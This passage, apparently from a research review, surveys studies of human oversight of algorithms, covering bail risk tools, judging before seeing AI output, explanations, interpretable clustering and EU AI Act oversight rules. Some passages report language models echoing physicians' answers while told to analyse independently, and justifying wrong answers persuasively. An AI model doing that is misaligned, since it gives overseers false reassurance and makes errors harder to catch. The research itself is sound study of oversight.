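*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that, unlike the evidence above, shows what judges would have decided without the algorithm. The Public Safety Assessment, a widely used risk tool, scored defendants on their age and criminal history. A formula then recommended either cash bail or release on a signature, with no deposit. The researchers randomly chose which cases came to the judge with the scores and the recommendation. They also calculated the recommendation for the other cases, so they could see how often the judge agreed with it without having seen it.

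| | Without the recommendation | With the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| **Cases** | 943 | 948 |
| **Decision matched the recommendation** | 70% | 76% |
| **Recommended cash bail, judge required none** | 57% | 48% |
| **Recommended no cash bail, judge required it** | 15% | 11% |
| **Judge required cash bail, all cases** | 25% | 26% |

The percentages in the third and fourth rows are shares of the cases with that recommendation. When shown the recommendations, the judge rejected about half of the harsh ones and about a tenth of the lenient ones, much like the judges in the mid-Atlantic city. The judge's decisions matched the recommendations 70% of the time without seeing them, and seeing them raised agreement by only about six percentage points.

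Random assignment also let the researchers get around part of the selective labels problem. Suppose each half of a trial has 1,000 defendants, of whom the same unknown number, N, would behave well if released on a signature. The judge releases 600 of those N on a signature without the recommendation and 620 with it. The number who face cash bail needlessly is then N − 600 in one half and N − 620 in the other, a difference of 20 whatever N is. The court can count the opposite mistake, releasing someone who then commits misconduct. The researchers can therefore tell which half had more mistakes without knowing the total in either.

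In the real trial, seeing the recommendation did not significantly change the judge's rate of mistakes. The researchers could not measure the tool's own error rate exactly, because the judge had required cash bail in some cases where the tool would not have. These were only 8% of cases, so the researchers could still estimate a useful range for the error rate. The tool alone would have made more mistakes than the judge in predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes, mostly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have behaved well.

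Ben-Michael and colleagues present their findings as an illustration of their method, and the final results could differ because the data were interim. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the study the first randomised field trial of its kind and consider it reasonably large. They conclude from the wider research that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges, with little sign that judges rely on them too much.

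The Wisconsin trial may not contradict the mid-Atlantic study's finding that most judges do worse than an algorithm, because the two made different comparisons. The mid-Atlantic study compared judges with an algorithm that released the same share of people. In Wisconsin, the tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge required it in about 25%. The tool may have ranked defendants well but used the wrong cut-off. If so, the judge was correcting for the cut-off one defendant at a time, and the high override rate was a reason to move it. The trial doesn't settle this, because it compares only final recommendations.

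### Extra knowledge and the cost of disagreeing

Nearly all of these officials knew something that the model did not, but how much this helped depended on the kind of information they had. The hotline staff in Allegheny County had correct records to check against a wrong score. The bail judges had both useful warnings and distracting details, and no one told them which were which. Most would not have learned the difference from experience either, because a judge never finds out what a detained defendant would have done if released.

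Vivid information seems especially likely to mislead officials. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study in which judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk of misconduct almost as often as those with a 48% risk. The judges tended to be lenient with high-risk defendants whose current charge was minor and strict with low-risk defendants whose current charge was serious. The model's data also included the charge, so the judges' mistake was to give it too much weight.

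Officials may also follow a recommendation because it protects them from blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that the advice changed the consequences judges faced for certain decisions. A judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice can point to that advice if the person commits a crime. Similarly, Polish clerks did not have to explain their decision when they accepted the computer's profile.

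Overriding a score can become riskier for an official even when the cases stay the same. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then soon returned to their usual practice. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed, so for a few weeks the judges overrode the algorithm less often without making noticeably better decisions.

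## Does it help to judge before seeing the output?

Polish clerks started from the computer's profile and then decided whether to change it. An organisation can instead have the reviewer read the case and record a judgement before seeing the model's output and making a final decision.

Judging before seeing the output should help, for three reasons. Reviewers who must enter their own answer have to look at the evidence, which guards against automation bias. The output can't affect a judgement they have already recorded, so anchoring can affect only the final decision. A wrong output is also easier to notice when it contradicts an answer the reviewer has just given.

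How reviewers resolve disagreements with the model matters more than whether they judge first. A reviewer who always keeps their first answer gains nothing from the model. The water company's reviewer disagreed with a more accurate model on 360 of 1,000 complaints. To beat the model, the reviewer would have had to choose correctly in more than 71% of those disagreements.

Judging first can therefore fail in several ways. People may defend a poor first judgement because they have committed to it. If they can't judge the case unaided, their first judgement is close to a guess, and a model output that differs from it may well be right. Making two judgements may also take longer than making one. The 45 complaints that the reviewer and the model both get wrong produce no disagreement, so nothing prompts a second look at them.

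### Judging defendants

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two online experiments that compared judging before and after seeing the AI's output. The researchers based the task on RisCanvi, a tool that officials in Catalonia use to assess how likely prison inmates are to reoffend. Officials confirm or change the tool's risk level without first recording their own, and they disagree with it 3.2% of the time, according to a figure the researchers cite.

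In the first experiment, 150 Spanish participants, few of whom had any background in justice, read three criminal cases. Each case had seven witness statements, which all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. A supposed AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

About half the participants judged each case as high, medium or low before they saw the AI's rating, and then confirmed or modified the rating. The others confirmed or modified the rating first and gave their own judgement afterwards.

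| Share of people who were right when the AI was wrong | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| **Own judgement** | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| **Decision to confirm or modify the AI's rating** | 43.2% | 34.2% |

The large difference in people's own judgements is between those who had not yet seen the wrong rating and those who had, so it is good evidence that a wrong rating does harm. But an organisation needs to know whether judging first keeps a wrong rating from affecting the decisions people make after they see it. The difference in those decisions was nine points and could easily be due to chance.

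Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 were right before they saw the wrong rating and only 32 were right afterwards. Only 10 ended up agreeing with the AI. The remaining 32 must have chosen "medium", the only other option. In a log of overrides, these 32 would appear as people who rejected a wrong output, although none of them gave the right answer. The Greek teachers who corrected only part of a wrong grade made a similar compromise.

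The second experiment had 260 Spanish speakers, mostly from Mexico and Spain, and nine cases, three of which the AI got wrong. The researchers removed the ambiguous statements, and participants now gave their own judgement of the probability of guilt on a scale from 0 to 100. When the statements pointed to innocence, the average was 18 among people who had not seen the AI's wrong rating and 28 among people who had. When the statements pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71, respectively.

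The advantage again disappeared when people confirmed or modified the AI's rating. In the group that judged first, 31.3% were right in all three cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 29.5% in the other group. These shares look low partly because the measure is strict. Someone with a 68% chance of being right in each case would get all three right only 31% of the time. The experiment doesn't rule out a modest benefit, because the margin of error extends to about 13 points in favour of judging first.

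### Professionals with an answer to defend

Agudo's participants changed their answers too readily. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) saw almost the opposite among 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eight recorded their findings before seeing the AI's, and 11 saw the X-ray and the AI's findings together.

The eight radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. When they disagreed with the AI, they changed their answer about 5% of the time. Deferring to the AI more often would probably have made them more accurate. The AI was 94% accurate, the radiologists' final answers were 90% accurate, and the two differed on 11% of findings, so the AI must have been right in about two thirds of the remaining disagreements. Accuracy was measured against a panel of radiologists. A finding counted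 as present if at least half of the panel had marked it, and the panel's members often disagreed with one another.

The group that saw the AI's findings at once agreed with them more often than the group that judged first, whether the findings were right or wrong. For findings on which the researchers expected experts to agree, the group that saw them at once was 96% accurate when the AI was right, against 94% for the group that judged first. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. These differences nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy was 91% for the group that saw the findings at once and 90% for the group that judged first.

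Judging first took no measurable extra time. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, although individual speeds varied so much that a small increase could have gone undetected. The radiologists who judged first still felt that the AI slowed them down more than the other group did, and they called it useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group.

Physicians were more willing to change their minds in a trial reported in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026). Seventy American physicians diagnosed patients from written descriptions with help from a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to compare its reasoning with the physicians'. Those who judged first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's analysis, while those who saw the analysis first scored 85%.

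The three-point difference between the final scores could be due to chance, but the physicians who saw the AI first scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone averaged 87%, so physicians generally had more to gain from its advice than to lose. Physicians who judged first took 57 seconds longer per case, which could also be due to chance. Excluding six physicians who had not followed the instructions raised the difference to 92 seconds, which was statistically significant.

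### Making people stop and think

Recording a judgement is a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that interrupts quick, habitual thinking at the moment of decision. Doctors use others, such as checklists and diagnostic pauses. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared three such steps with ordinary AI advice. The 199 online workers in the study looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

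Some workers saw the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to enter their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before the suggestion appeared. The researchers combined the results for these three designs, which did not differ significantly from one another.

| Share of right ingredients | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Meals where the AI was wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |
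| **All meals** | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forced reflection recovered 19 of the 41 points of accuracy that people lost when they saw a wrong suggestion. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that people did worse on meals where the AI was right. The figures in the table imply that their accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to 67%.

Agudo and colleagues cite this experiment in support of judging first, but its combined figures can't show that recording an answer works better than a 30-second wait. When the AI was wrong, forced reflection helped people find the right ingredient whether or not they generally enjoyed hard thinking. Only those who enjoyed it more also became significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement.

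When the AI was wrong, people performed best with the designs they trusted and liked least. An organisation that asks reviewers to judge before seeing the output should therefore expect some to try to bypass this, perhaps by entering any answer just to make the output appear.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment, published in npj Digital Medicine on 13 November 2026, in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose accuracy the researchers reduced in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six physicians (12.5%) volunteered that the AI had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly.

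Neely reports that forming a view before seeing the AI's answer did not improve performance. In the last block, the group that did so scored 52%, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first.

Neely's post is a second-hand account and gives no statistical test for that difference. The two scores average 58.5%, close to the overall figure of about 58%, which suggests two groups of about 24 physicians each. At that size, a 13-point difference would be statistically significant if individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, but not if the standard deviation were 25. The result is a good reason to doubt that judging first reliably protects people, but weaker evidence that it harms them.

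The last block is also hard to interpret because the researchers deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues. If a physician relied on a misleading cue, judging first would have committed them to a wrong answer before the AI gave its own. In this block, it seems that the AI was always wrong and the evidence was also harder to judge unaided, so the scores can't separate the two effects. Neely adds that 38% of the physicians were still in training and that most real failures are less abrupt.

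### Right advice and wrong advice

Reviewers who judge first may be less likely to follow wrong advice but slower to accept right advice. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested both possibilities in an experiment with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university, 218 of whom were in the main analysis.

The trainees read 12 classroom scenarios and, for each, chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. Two groups received AI recommendations, six right and six wrong as judged by a panel of experts, and a third group had no AI. One scenario described a student who rarely spoke in class but took notes and completed the work. The wrong recommendation was to call on students at random, on the grounds that the silence showed a lack of engagement.

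| Share of final answers with the right plan and reason | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong recommendation** | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| **Right recommendation** | 65.2% | 66.2% |

The trainees gave these final answers after seeing the recommendation, so the answers are better evidence that judging first protects against wrong recommendations than the participants' own judgements in Agudo's experiments. When the recommendation was wrong, trainees who judged first did about as well as trainees without AI, while those who saw the AI first did worse. Judging first did not make trainees rigid either, since they changed a wrong answer to the right one in 19.5% of the items with a right recommendation.

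It is less certain that judging first does no harm when the model's advice is right. The margin of error runs from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of about three. The uncertainty matters because a good model's advice is usually right. If judging first gains 16.2 points when the model is wrong and loses one point when it is right, it improves overall accuracy only if the model is wrong more than about 6% of the time. If the loss is 12 points, the model would have to be wrong more than about 43% of the time.

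The same calculation is possible for two of the earlier experiments.

| | Gain when the AI is wrong | Loss when the AI is right | Error rate above which accuracy improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Yan, trainee teachers** | 16 points | 1 point | about 6% |
| **Buçinca and colleagues, three designs combined** | 19 points | about 5 points | about 20% |
| **Fogliato and colleagues, findings with little expected disagreement** | 4 points | 2 points | about 33% |

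These thresholds are rough, since some of the gains and losses could be chance. But a 2% error rate is below all of them, so for a model that accurate, judging first would slightly reduce accuracy on average. An organisation might accept that if a missed error does much more damage than a needless change.

### Why the results differ

Yan randomised the order and varied the quality of the advice within the same experiment, and the effect of order depended significantly on that quality. Advice quality is the only one of the possible explanations that an experiment has tested directly. It helps explain why judging first or forced reflection can make little difference to overall accuracy. It doesn't explain why Yan's trainees resisted wrong advice while Agudo's participants gave up correct judgements.

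Reviewers' skill may help explain these results. Physicians with mismatched cues may have had no reliable first judgement to defend, and in the mammogram experiment very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners. But being able to judge a case unaided is evidently not enough, since two thirds of Agudo's participants judged correctly on their own in the first experiment and many still abandoned the right answer. To test the role of skill, researchers would need to measure reviewers' unaided accuracy, then randomise whether they judge before or after seeing the output, among both strong and weak reviewers.

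The results may also differ because the tasks ended differently. Agudo's participants finished by confirming or modifying the AI's rating, so they started from its answer again, while Yan's trainees entered their final plan and reason as a new answer. Agudo's participants could also easily compromise by choosing "Medium", whereas Yan's options had no midpoint. An experiment could vary these features while keeping the cases and advice the same.

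Judging first may also make less difference when a finding is critical to the animal's health. In Fogliato's study, when the AI flagged a non-critical finding, radiologists who saw the flag at once agreed with it in 76% of their answers, compared with 65% for those who judged first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. The researchers made this comparison only after seeing their main results, so it still needs to be tested in another experiment.

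In all of these experiments, people chose among answers that someone else had defined. There is much less evidence for groupings with no prior definition. One DECODE expert who tended to read the machine's explanations first reversed three decisions after looking at the passages again. To judge a whole scheme first, reviewers would have to propose their own groups before seeing the model's.

### Keeping the two judgements apart

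Judging first can also influence the AI. In Everett's trial, physicians who judged first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case independently, but in a sample of 58 cases its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Agreement is falsely reassuring if the AI is repeating the physician's answer. An organisation can avoid this by generating the AI's analysis before the system receives the reviewer's answer.

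Agudo and colleagues suggest going further by having a person make the decision, an AI give a second opinion, and someone else examine the disagreements. Breast screening is a working example, because two readers often assess each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in which AI replaced the second radiologist. Cancer detection stayed about the same, but 38% more cases went to arbitration, where radiologists settle disagreements.

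The extra work could be considerable in other settings. The water company would have to send 360 of its 1,000 complaints to a third person, and it would still miss the 45 that the reviewer and the model both got wrong.

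## Do explanations help a reviewer find the error?

When the water company's reviewer and its model label a complaint differently, someone has to work out which label is right. Many systems include explanations with their answers to make this easier. A model might highlight the words that counted most towards "billing", or a language model might write two sentences supporting that label.

Some explanations let the reviewer check the answer, while others only make it sound right. If the screen shows the customer's sentence "you charged me twice in March", the reviewer can see that the complaint is about a bill. If the explanation is only that the wording is typical of billing complaints, the reviewer has a reason to agree but can't test it without reading the complaint.

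### Checking an answer and being persuaded by it

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they make the AI's answer easier to check. For example, if an AI's answer is that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit, a person would have to solve the maze to check it unaided. If the AI draws the path, the person only has to follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Similarly, a quoted sentence from a trustworthy source lets a person easily check an answer about where Albert Einstein was born.

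Their contrasting example is a film review that a model wrongly classes as positive. The model highlights an opening line that praises the special effects. The highlight may correctly show what influenced the model, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. A reader can learn this only by reading the rest of the review, which the highlight was supposed to make unnecessary. Fok and Weld conclude that, for a single decision, it matters little whether an explanation accurately describes how the model works.

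Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. In five cases they judged that the explanation let people check the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the pair did better than either alone only three times, and in those three it also did so when people saw just the AI's answer and its confidence, without an explanation. But they decided which explanations were checkable after the results were public, so the table is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been.

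Checking is harder when the AI has to choose the best of several answers. Suppose a maze has three exits and the AI names the one with the shortest route. Drawing that route proves that the exit is reachable, but not that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest route to all three, though they haven't tested this. Categories pose the same problem. A quoted sentence about a charge shows that a complaint could belong in billing, but the reviewer may also need to see the best evidence for the other categories, leaks and repairs.

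A reviewer may find nothing in the file to check a score against. A social worker can see which inputs raised a family's score, but a list of those inputs can't show that 14% is the right probability. Fok and Weld make a similar point about predicting whether someone will reoffend, since the outcome depends partly on information that neither the reviewer nor the model can have.

### More agreement with right and wrong answers

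*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested AI explanations on three tasks with 1,626 online workers. Workers judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers picked items on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that always following it would not produce especially good results. Some workers saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation: highlighted text for the reviews, or a short written argument for the logic questions.

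| Beer reviews | Share judged correctly |
|---|---|
| **People alone** | 82% |
| **AI alone** | 84% |
| **People with the AI's answer and confidence** | 89% |
| **The same, with the AI's main reasons highlighted** | 88% |

The one-point difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, and explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and logic questions, people who saw the reasons for the AI's answer did better when the answer was right and worse when it was wrong.

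The book reviews were an exception, because highlights improved accuracy on them by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on those reviews for themselves. Workers learned after every item whether they had been right, so they may have come to trust the AI less.

When one of the researchers selected the most convincing phrases by hand, workers found them more useful than the AI's own highlights but were no more accurate. In a sample of comments from workers who had seen explanations, 42% mentioned using them and only 5% mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning.

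*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with a similar pattern. Written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be chance. Explanations therefore improved overall results, but the paper warns against concluding that they helped people tell right advice from wrong. If most advice is right, people can become more accurate just by agreeing more often.

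### When checking costs less than doing the task

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggest that so many explanations fail because people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from a right answer. If checking an explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, many people will skip both and accept the AI's answer.

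Five studies with 731 people tested whether explanations help people catch an AI's errors, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI picked the right exit 80% of the time. In the first study, half of the 340 participants saw only its choice, and the other half also saw its route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

The highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit on mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares. On 50 by 50 mazes, people with the route accepted fewer wrong exits and were more accurate overall. The smaller mazes were easy enough that the route saved people little effort.

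The form of the explanation also mattered. In the second study, participants saw the route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". They accepted more wrong exits than people who saw it highlighted, and about as many as people who had no explanation. In a small exploratory test, the route turned blue after passing through a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit.

People also checked more, and accepted fewer wrong exits, when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Beck and colleagues' bonus, which was harder to win, did not have this effect.

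These results are consistent with those of Bansal's team. Judging a beer review took only around 17 seconds, so explanations could save little effort, and a highlighted phrase couldn't settle the question. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the arguments for the logic questions were too hard to check. Consult's reviewers spent a median of 19 seconds on each answer, so a paragraph justifying every theme could easily take longer to read than the answer.

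Explanations also work unusually well for mazes, because any route to a wrong exit has to break through a wall. A wrong category can come with a reason that contains no visible mistake. In the emissions experiment, highlighting the table cell behind each figure would probably have helped people notice a figure from the wrong year, but it would have done little to expose a figure that broke a rule.

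### Passages from the source and reasons written by a model

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of explanation on a task much closer to office work. People checked details such as a study's location and findings, which an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the details were wrong.

One group of reviewers judging the AI's answers had the full article, a second had the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and a third had a language model's explanation of why the answer was appropriate. The paragraphs and the explanations both made reviewers faster. Reviewers with the paragraphs were about as accurate as those with the full article, but those with the explanations caught fewer errors. The researchers had instructed the language model to justify every answer, right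 or wrong, although it sometimes pointed out the mistake instead. Early signs suggested that the full article was still the safest choice for complicated answers.

A model's written reasons do less harm when they stay close to the evidence. *Show me the evidence* (2026) tested fact-checking explanations that picked out relevant parts of the evidence and described how these led to the AI's verdict. People who saw them accepted wrong verdicts no more often than people who saw no explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that they didn't accept fewer wrong verdicts either, although they found the explanations helpful.

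A full chain of reasoning may not help someone who can already judge the answer. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked 19 students whether a model's answers to competition maths problems were correct. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's working. With so few students, the drop could be due to chance.

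Zhu and colleagues then used AI models as the judges, which let them test many more answers. Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended to give justifications that were less useful for detecting their wrong answers. A training stage that rewards preferred responses also made some errors harder to detect, perhaps because it made every response more fluent. Rewording the justifications or adding carefully graded expressions of doubt didn't help. It did help to add information from outside the original justification, such as a comparison with the model's other attempts at the same problem or the result of a separate fact-check.

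### Did explanations cause harmful changes of mind?

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) argues that explanations can lead people to abandon correct judgements. In the experiment, 200 people judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, with help from an AI. Of these, 102 also saw how features of the car had influenced the AI's answer. The researchers altered some of the AI's inputs so that it was right only half the time.

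Over the 12 cars, participants averaged about 1.0 negative consultations, in which they gave up a correct first judgement for the AI's wrong answer, and about 0.6 positive consultations, in which they replaced a wrong first judgement with the AI's right answer.

The argument is based on how transparent people felt the AI was. Those who found it more transparent also considered it more competent and gave it more responsibility for the result, and both attitudes were associated with more negative consultations. Among people with similar attitudes, those who found the AI more transparent had fewer negative consultations. Overall, the estimated effect of perceived transparency was almost identical for negative consultations (0.173) and positive ones (0.174).

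However, the researchers randomised only the explanation, and its own correlation with negative consultations was weak, at 0.105. If there were no real link, chance would produce a correlation at least that far from zero in about one in seven samples of 200 people. Participants rated the AI's transparency after finishing all 12 cars, so some may have rated it more highly because they had often followed its advice. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that people who feel well informed will find more errors, but it doesn't establish that showing the explanations caused more harmful changes of mind.

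### Turning clusters into rules

In all these experiments, people could compare the AI's answer with a correct one. An explanation of a cluster has a more basic purpose, which is to tell the reviewer what puts a case in the group. This can be hard to see with k-means, because membership depends on a case's distance from every centre, measured across all its features at once. *Near-optimal Algorithms for Explainable k-Medians and k-Means* (2021) points out that a person can't easily tell even which cluster a point belongs to.

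In *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering*, Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2020) replace the distances used to assign cases to clusters with a small decision tree. Each question in the tree compares one feature with one cut-off, such as "more than three earlier complaints?", and the answers lead to a single cluster. With k clusters, placing a case takes at most k − 1 questions.

Their algorithm starts from the centres that k-means has found. It considers every cut-off on every feature that leaves at least one centre on each side, and chooses the one that separates the fewest cases from their own centres. It sets those cases aside as mistakes, then repeats the process on each side until every group has one centre. In an illustration with five clusters, the four chosen cut-offs separated 1, 2, 12 and 0 cases from their centres.

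Simple rules usually fit the data less closely than the original clusters do. Dasgupta and colleagues call the loss the price of explainability. For k-means it is a ratio of squared errors:

price = E(clusters from the tree) / E(best clusters without a tree)

A price of 1 means that the rules make the clustering no worse. With two clusters, a single cut-off can always keep the price at 4 or below. Gamlath, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Nearly-Tight and Oblivious Algorithms for Explainable Clustering*, proved that the worst-case price grows at least in proportion to the number of clusters. Both results describe the worst case, and the price is often much lower.

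### Sixty customers and one cut-off

Suppose the water company clusters 60 customers by their number of earlier complaints and how many weeks they have waited for a reply. Ten customers fall at each of six points. K-means finds two clusters, with centres at (1,1) and (4,4), and the company names them "minor" and "serious".

| Earlier complaints | Weeks waiting | K-means cluster | Rule: serious if more than three earlier complaints |
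|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Minor | Minor |
| 0 | 3 | Minor | Minor |
| 3 | 0 | Minor | Minor |
| 2 | 5 | Serious | **Minor** |
| 5 | 2 | Serious | Serious |
| 5 | 5 | Serious | Serious |

The rule misplaces the ten customers who have complained only twice before but have waited five weeks. The squared error rises from 240 to 292.5, a factor of about 1.22. No other single cut-off does better. Defining "serious" as a wait of more than three weeks gives the same error, but misplaces the ten customers with five earlier complaints and a two-week wait instead.

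Adding a second question removes the mistakes. If the company calls a customer serious after more than three earlier complaints or more than three weeks of waiting, its labels match the k-means clusters exactly. With dozens of features, though, an exact set of rules might be too long for anyone to use.

The company also has to decide whether to use the one-question rule to assign customers or only to describe the k-means clusters. If it uses the rule to assign customers, the explanation is always accurate, and ten customers end up in a different group from the one k-means chose. If it uses the rule only as a description, reviewers will get a false account of why those ten customers are in the serious group.

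### A clear boundary can still be a bad one

The survey *Interpretable Clustering* (2024) describes a decision tree as making the reasoning behind each assignment "explicit and verifiable". That is fair, at least for assignments, because a reviewer can compare a customer's record with the tree's cut-off and catch a mistake in seconds.

The reviewer still can't tell whether three earlier complaints is a sensible boundary. The rule depends on the company's decisions to use two clusters and to count one extra complaint the same as one extra week of waiting. Knowing the exact boundary between two profiles would not have helped a Polish clerk learn that it came from a quota.

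The usual way of grading such rules doesn't test the boundary either. According to *Explainable Evidential Clustering* (2025), developers commonly treat the clusters as the truth and measure how well the tree agrees with them. A tree would therefore get a perfect score for exactly reproducing a useless clustering.

High agreement between a decision tree and the original clusters can hide the loss of a whole cluster. Dasgupta and colleagues describe a dataset with two dense clusters of 500 points each and a third cluster of two points, far from both. A standard decision-tree method first separates the dense clusters, and the same cut splits the distant pair. If the tree is limited to three groups, one of the pair ends up in a dense group. The tree then agrees with the clusters on 1,001 of 1,002 points, but the small cluster no longer exists. That cluster could be the one that matters most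 to a company looking for rare hazards.

Readable rules are more useful to someone with outside knowledge. Bansal and colleagues cite a model of pneumonia deaths that doctors could inspect as a whole. It predicted a lower risk of dying for patients with a history of asthma, and the doctors suspected that this came from a misleading pattern in the data. Similarly, a water engineer who read the company's rules could notice that none of them mentions water quality. Fok and Weld limit their argument to single decisions and accept that explanations may be more valuable for auditing a whole model.

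*Explaining Black-Box Clustering Pipelines With Cluster-Explorer* (2024) reports a small study with 36 ratings of cluster explanations. The paper's own method averaged 5.92 and a decision tree averaged 3.42. People liked the tree's brevity but marked it down for its errors. The ratings measure how much people liked the explanations, but not whether anyone could use them to find a misplaced case. A group that is easy to describe can still mislead, as Johnson's participants found.

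### Borderline cases, rival evidence and neighbours

Other aids give the reviewer something to compare with the model's answer. The simplest is the model's confidence. In Bansal's experiment with beer reviews, the 25 items on which the AI was less confident contained seven of its eight errors, so a reviewer short of time could concentrate on those. But everyone who had the AI's help saw its confidence, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of seeing the confidence from the benefit of seeing the answer.

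An analyst can calculate the smallest change that would move a case to another cluster, and *Counterfactual Explanations for k-means and Gaussian Clustering* (2025) presents methods for doing so. In the example of the 60 customers, k-means puts a customer in the serious group when earlier complaints plus weeks of waiting total more than five. Someone with two complaints and a five-week wait would move to the minor group if the wait were under three weeks. A reviewer can judge whether that difference should matter, and so assess the boundary as well as the case.

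People may find counterfactual explanations hard to follow. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), which concerns predictions rather than clusters, people given counterfactual explanations tended to understand the interface less well, though some called the explanations helpful and easy to read. These findings are about understanding, so they don't show whether counterfactuals help people find errors.

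Bansal's team tested rival evidence on people. One version of the screen highlighted the best evidence for both a positive and a negative review, and another did so only when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those low-confidence reviews, as the researchers had hoped, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. The AI was right on 18 of the 25 low-confidence beer reviews, so disagreeing with it more often could easily turn right answers into wrong ones as well as correct its mistakes.

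A reviewer can test a group's description by looking for counterexamples, such as meter complaints that the algorithm left out of a cluster titled "complaints about meters". Johnson and colleagues recommended this search but did not test whether it helps.

Showing people similar cases has had mixed results as an aid to single decisions. Fok and Weld's table includes an image experiment in which people saw the nearest matching examples. The person and the AI together beat both the person alone and the AI alone, but they also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence. In another image experiment, people saw typical examples of each class and maps of the important areas, and the pair did not beat both.

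Reviewers could learn more about a scheme by seeing cases from neighbouring groups. A DECODE expert noticed an arbitrary border by comparing two features side by side, though that study had no comparison group without this view. The water company could likewise show each complaint next to the most similar ones from other groups. A reviewer reading about brown water after a pipe repair might then see that complaints filed under billing and staff conduct also mention brown water. This would work only if the company's similarity measure gave enough weight to the colour of the water.

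## What must an organisation give the reviewer, and what does the law require?

A screen that shows neighbouring complaints helps reviewers only if they have time to read the complaints and can change the result without being penalised. Both conditions depend mostly on the employer. The law sets some minimum standards, but most of them concern decisions about individual people.

### The EU's AI Act

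The AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the *provider*, which develops a system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, notice anomalies and stop the system. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output "in any particular situation".

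Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. But both may see the system's answer first. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where the rule is considered disproportionate under the law.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

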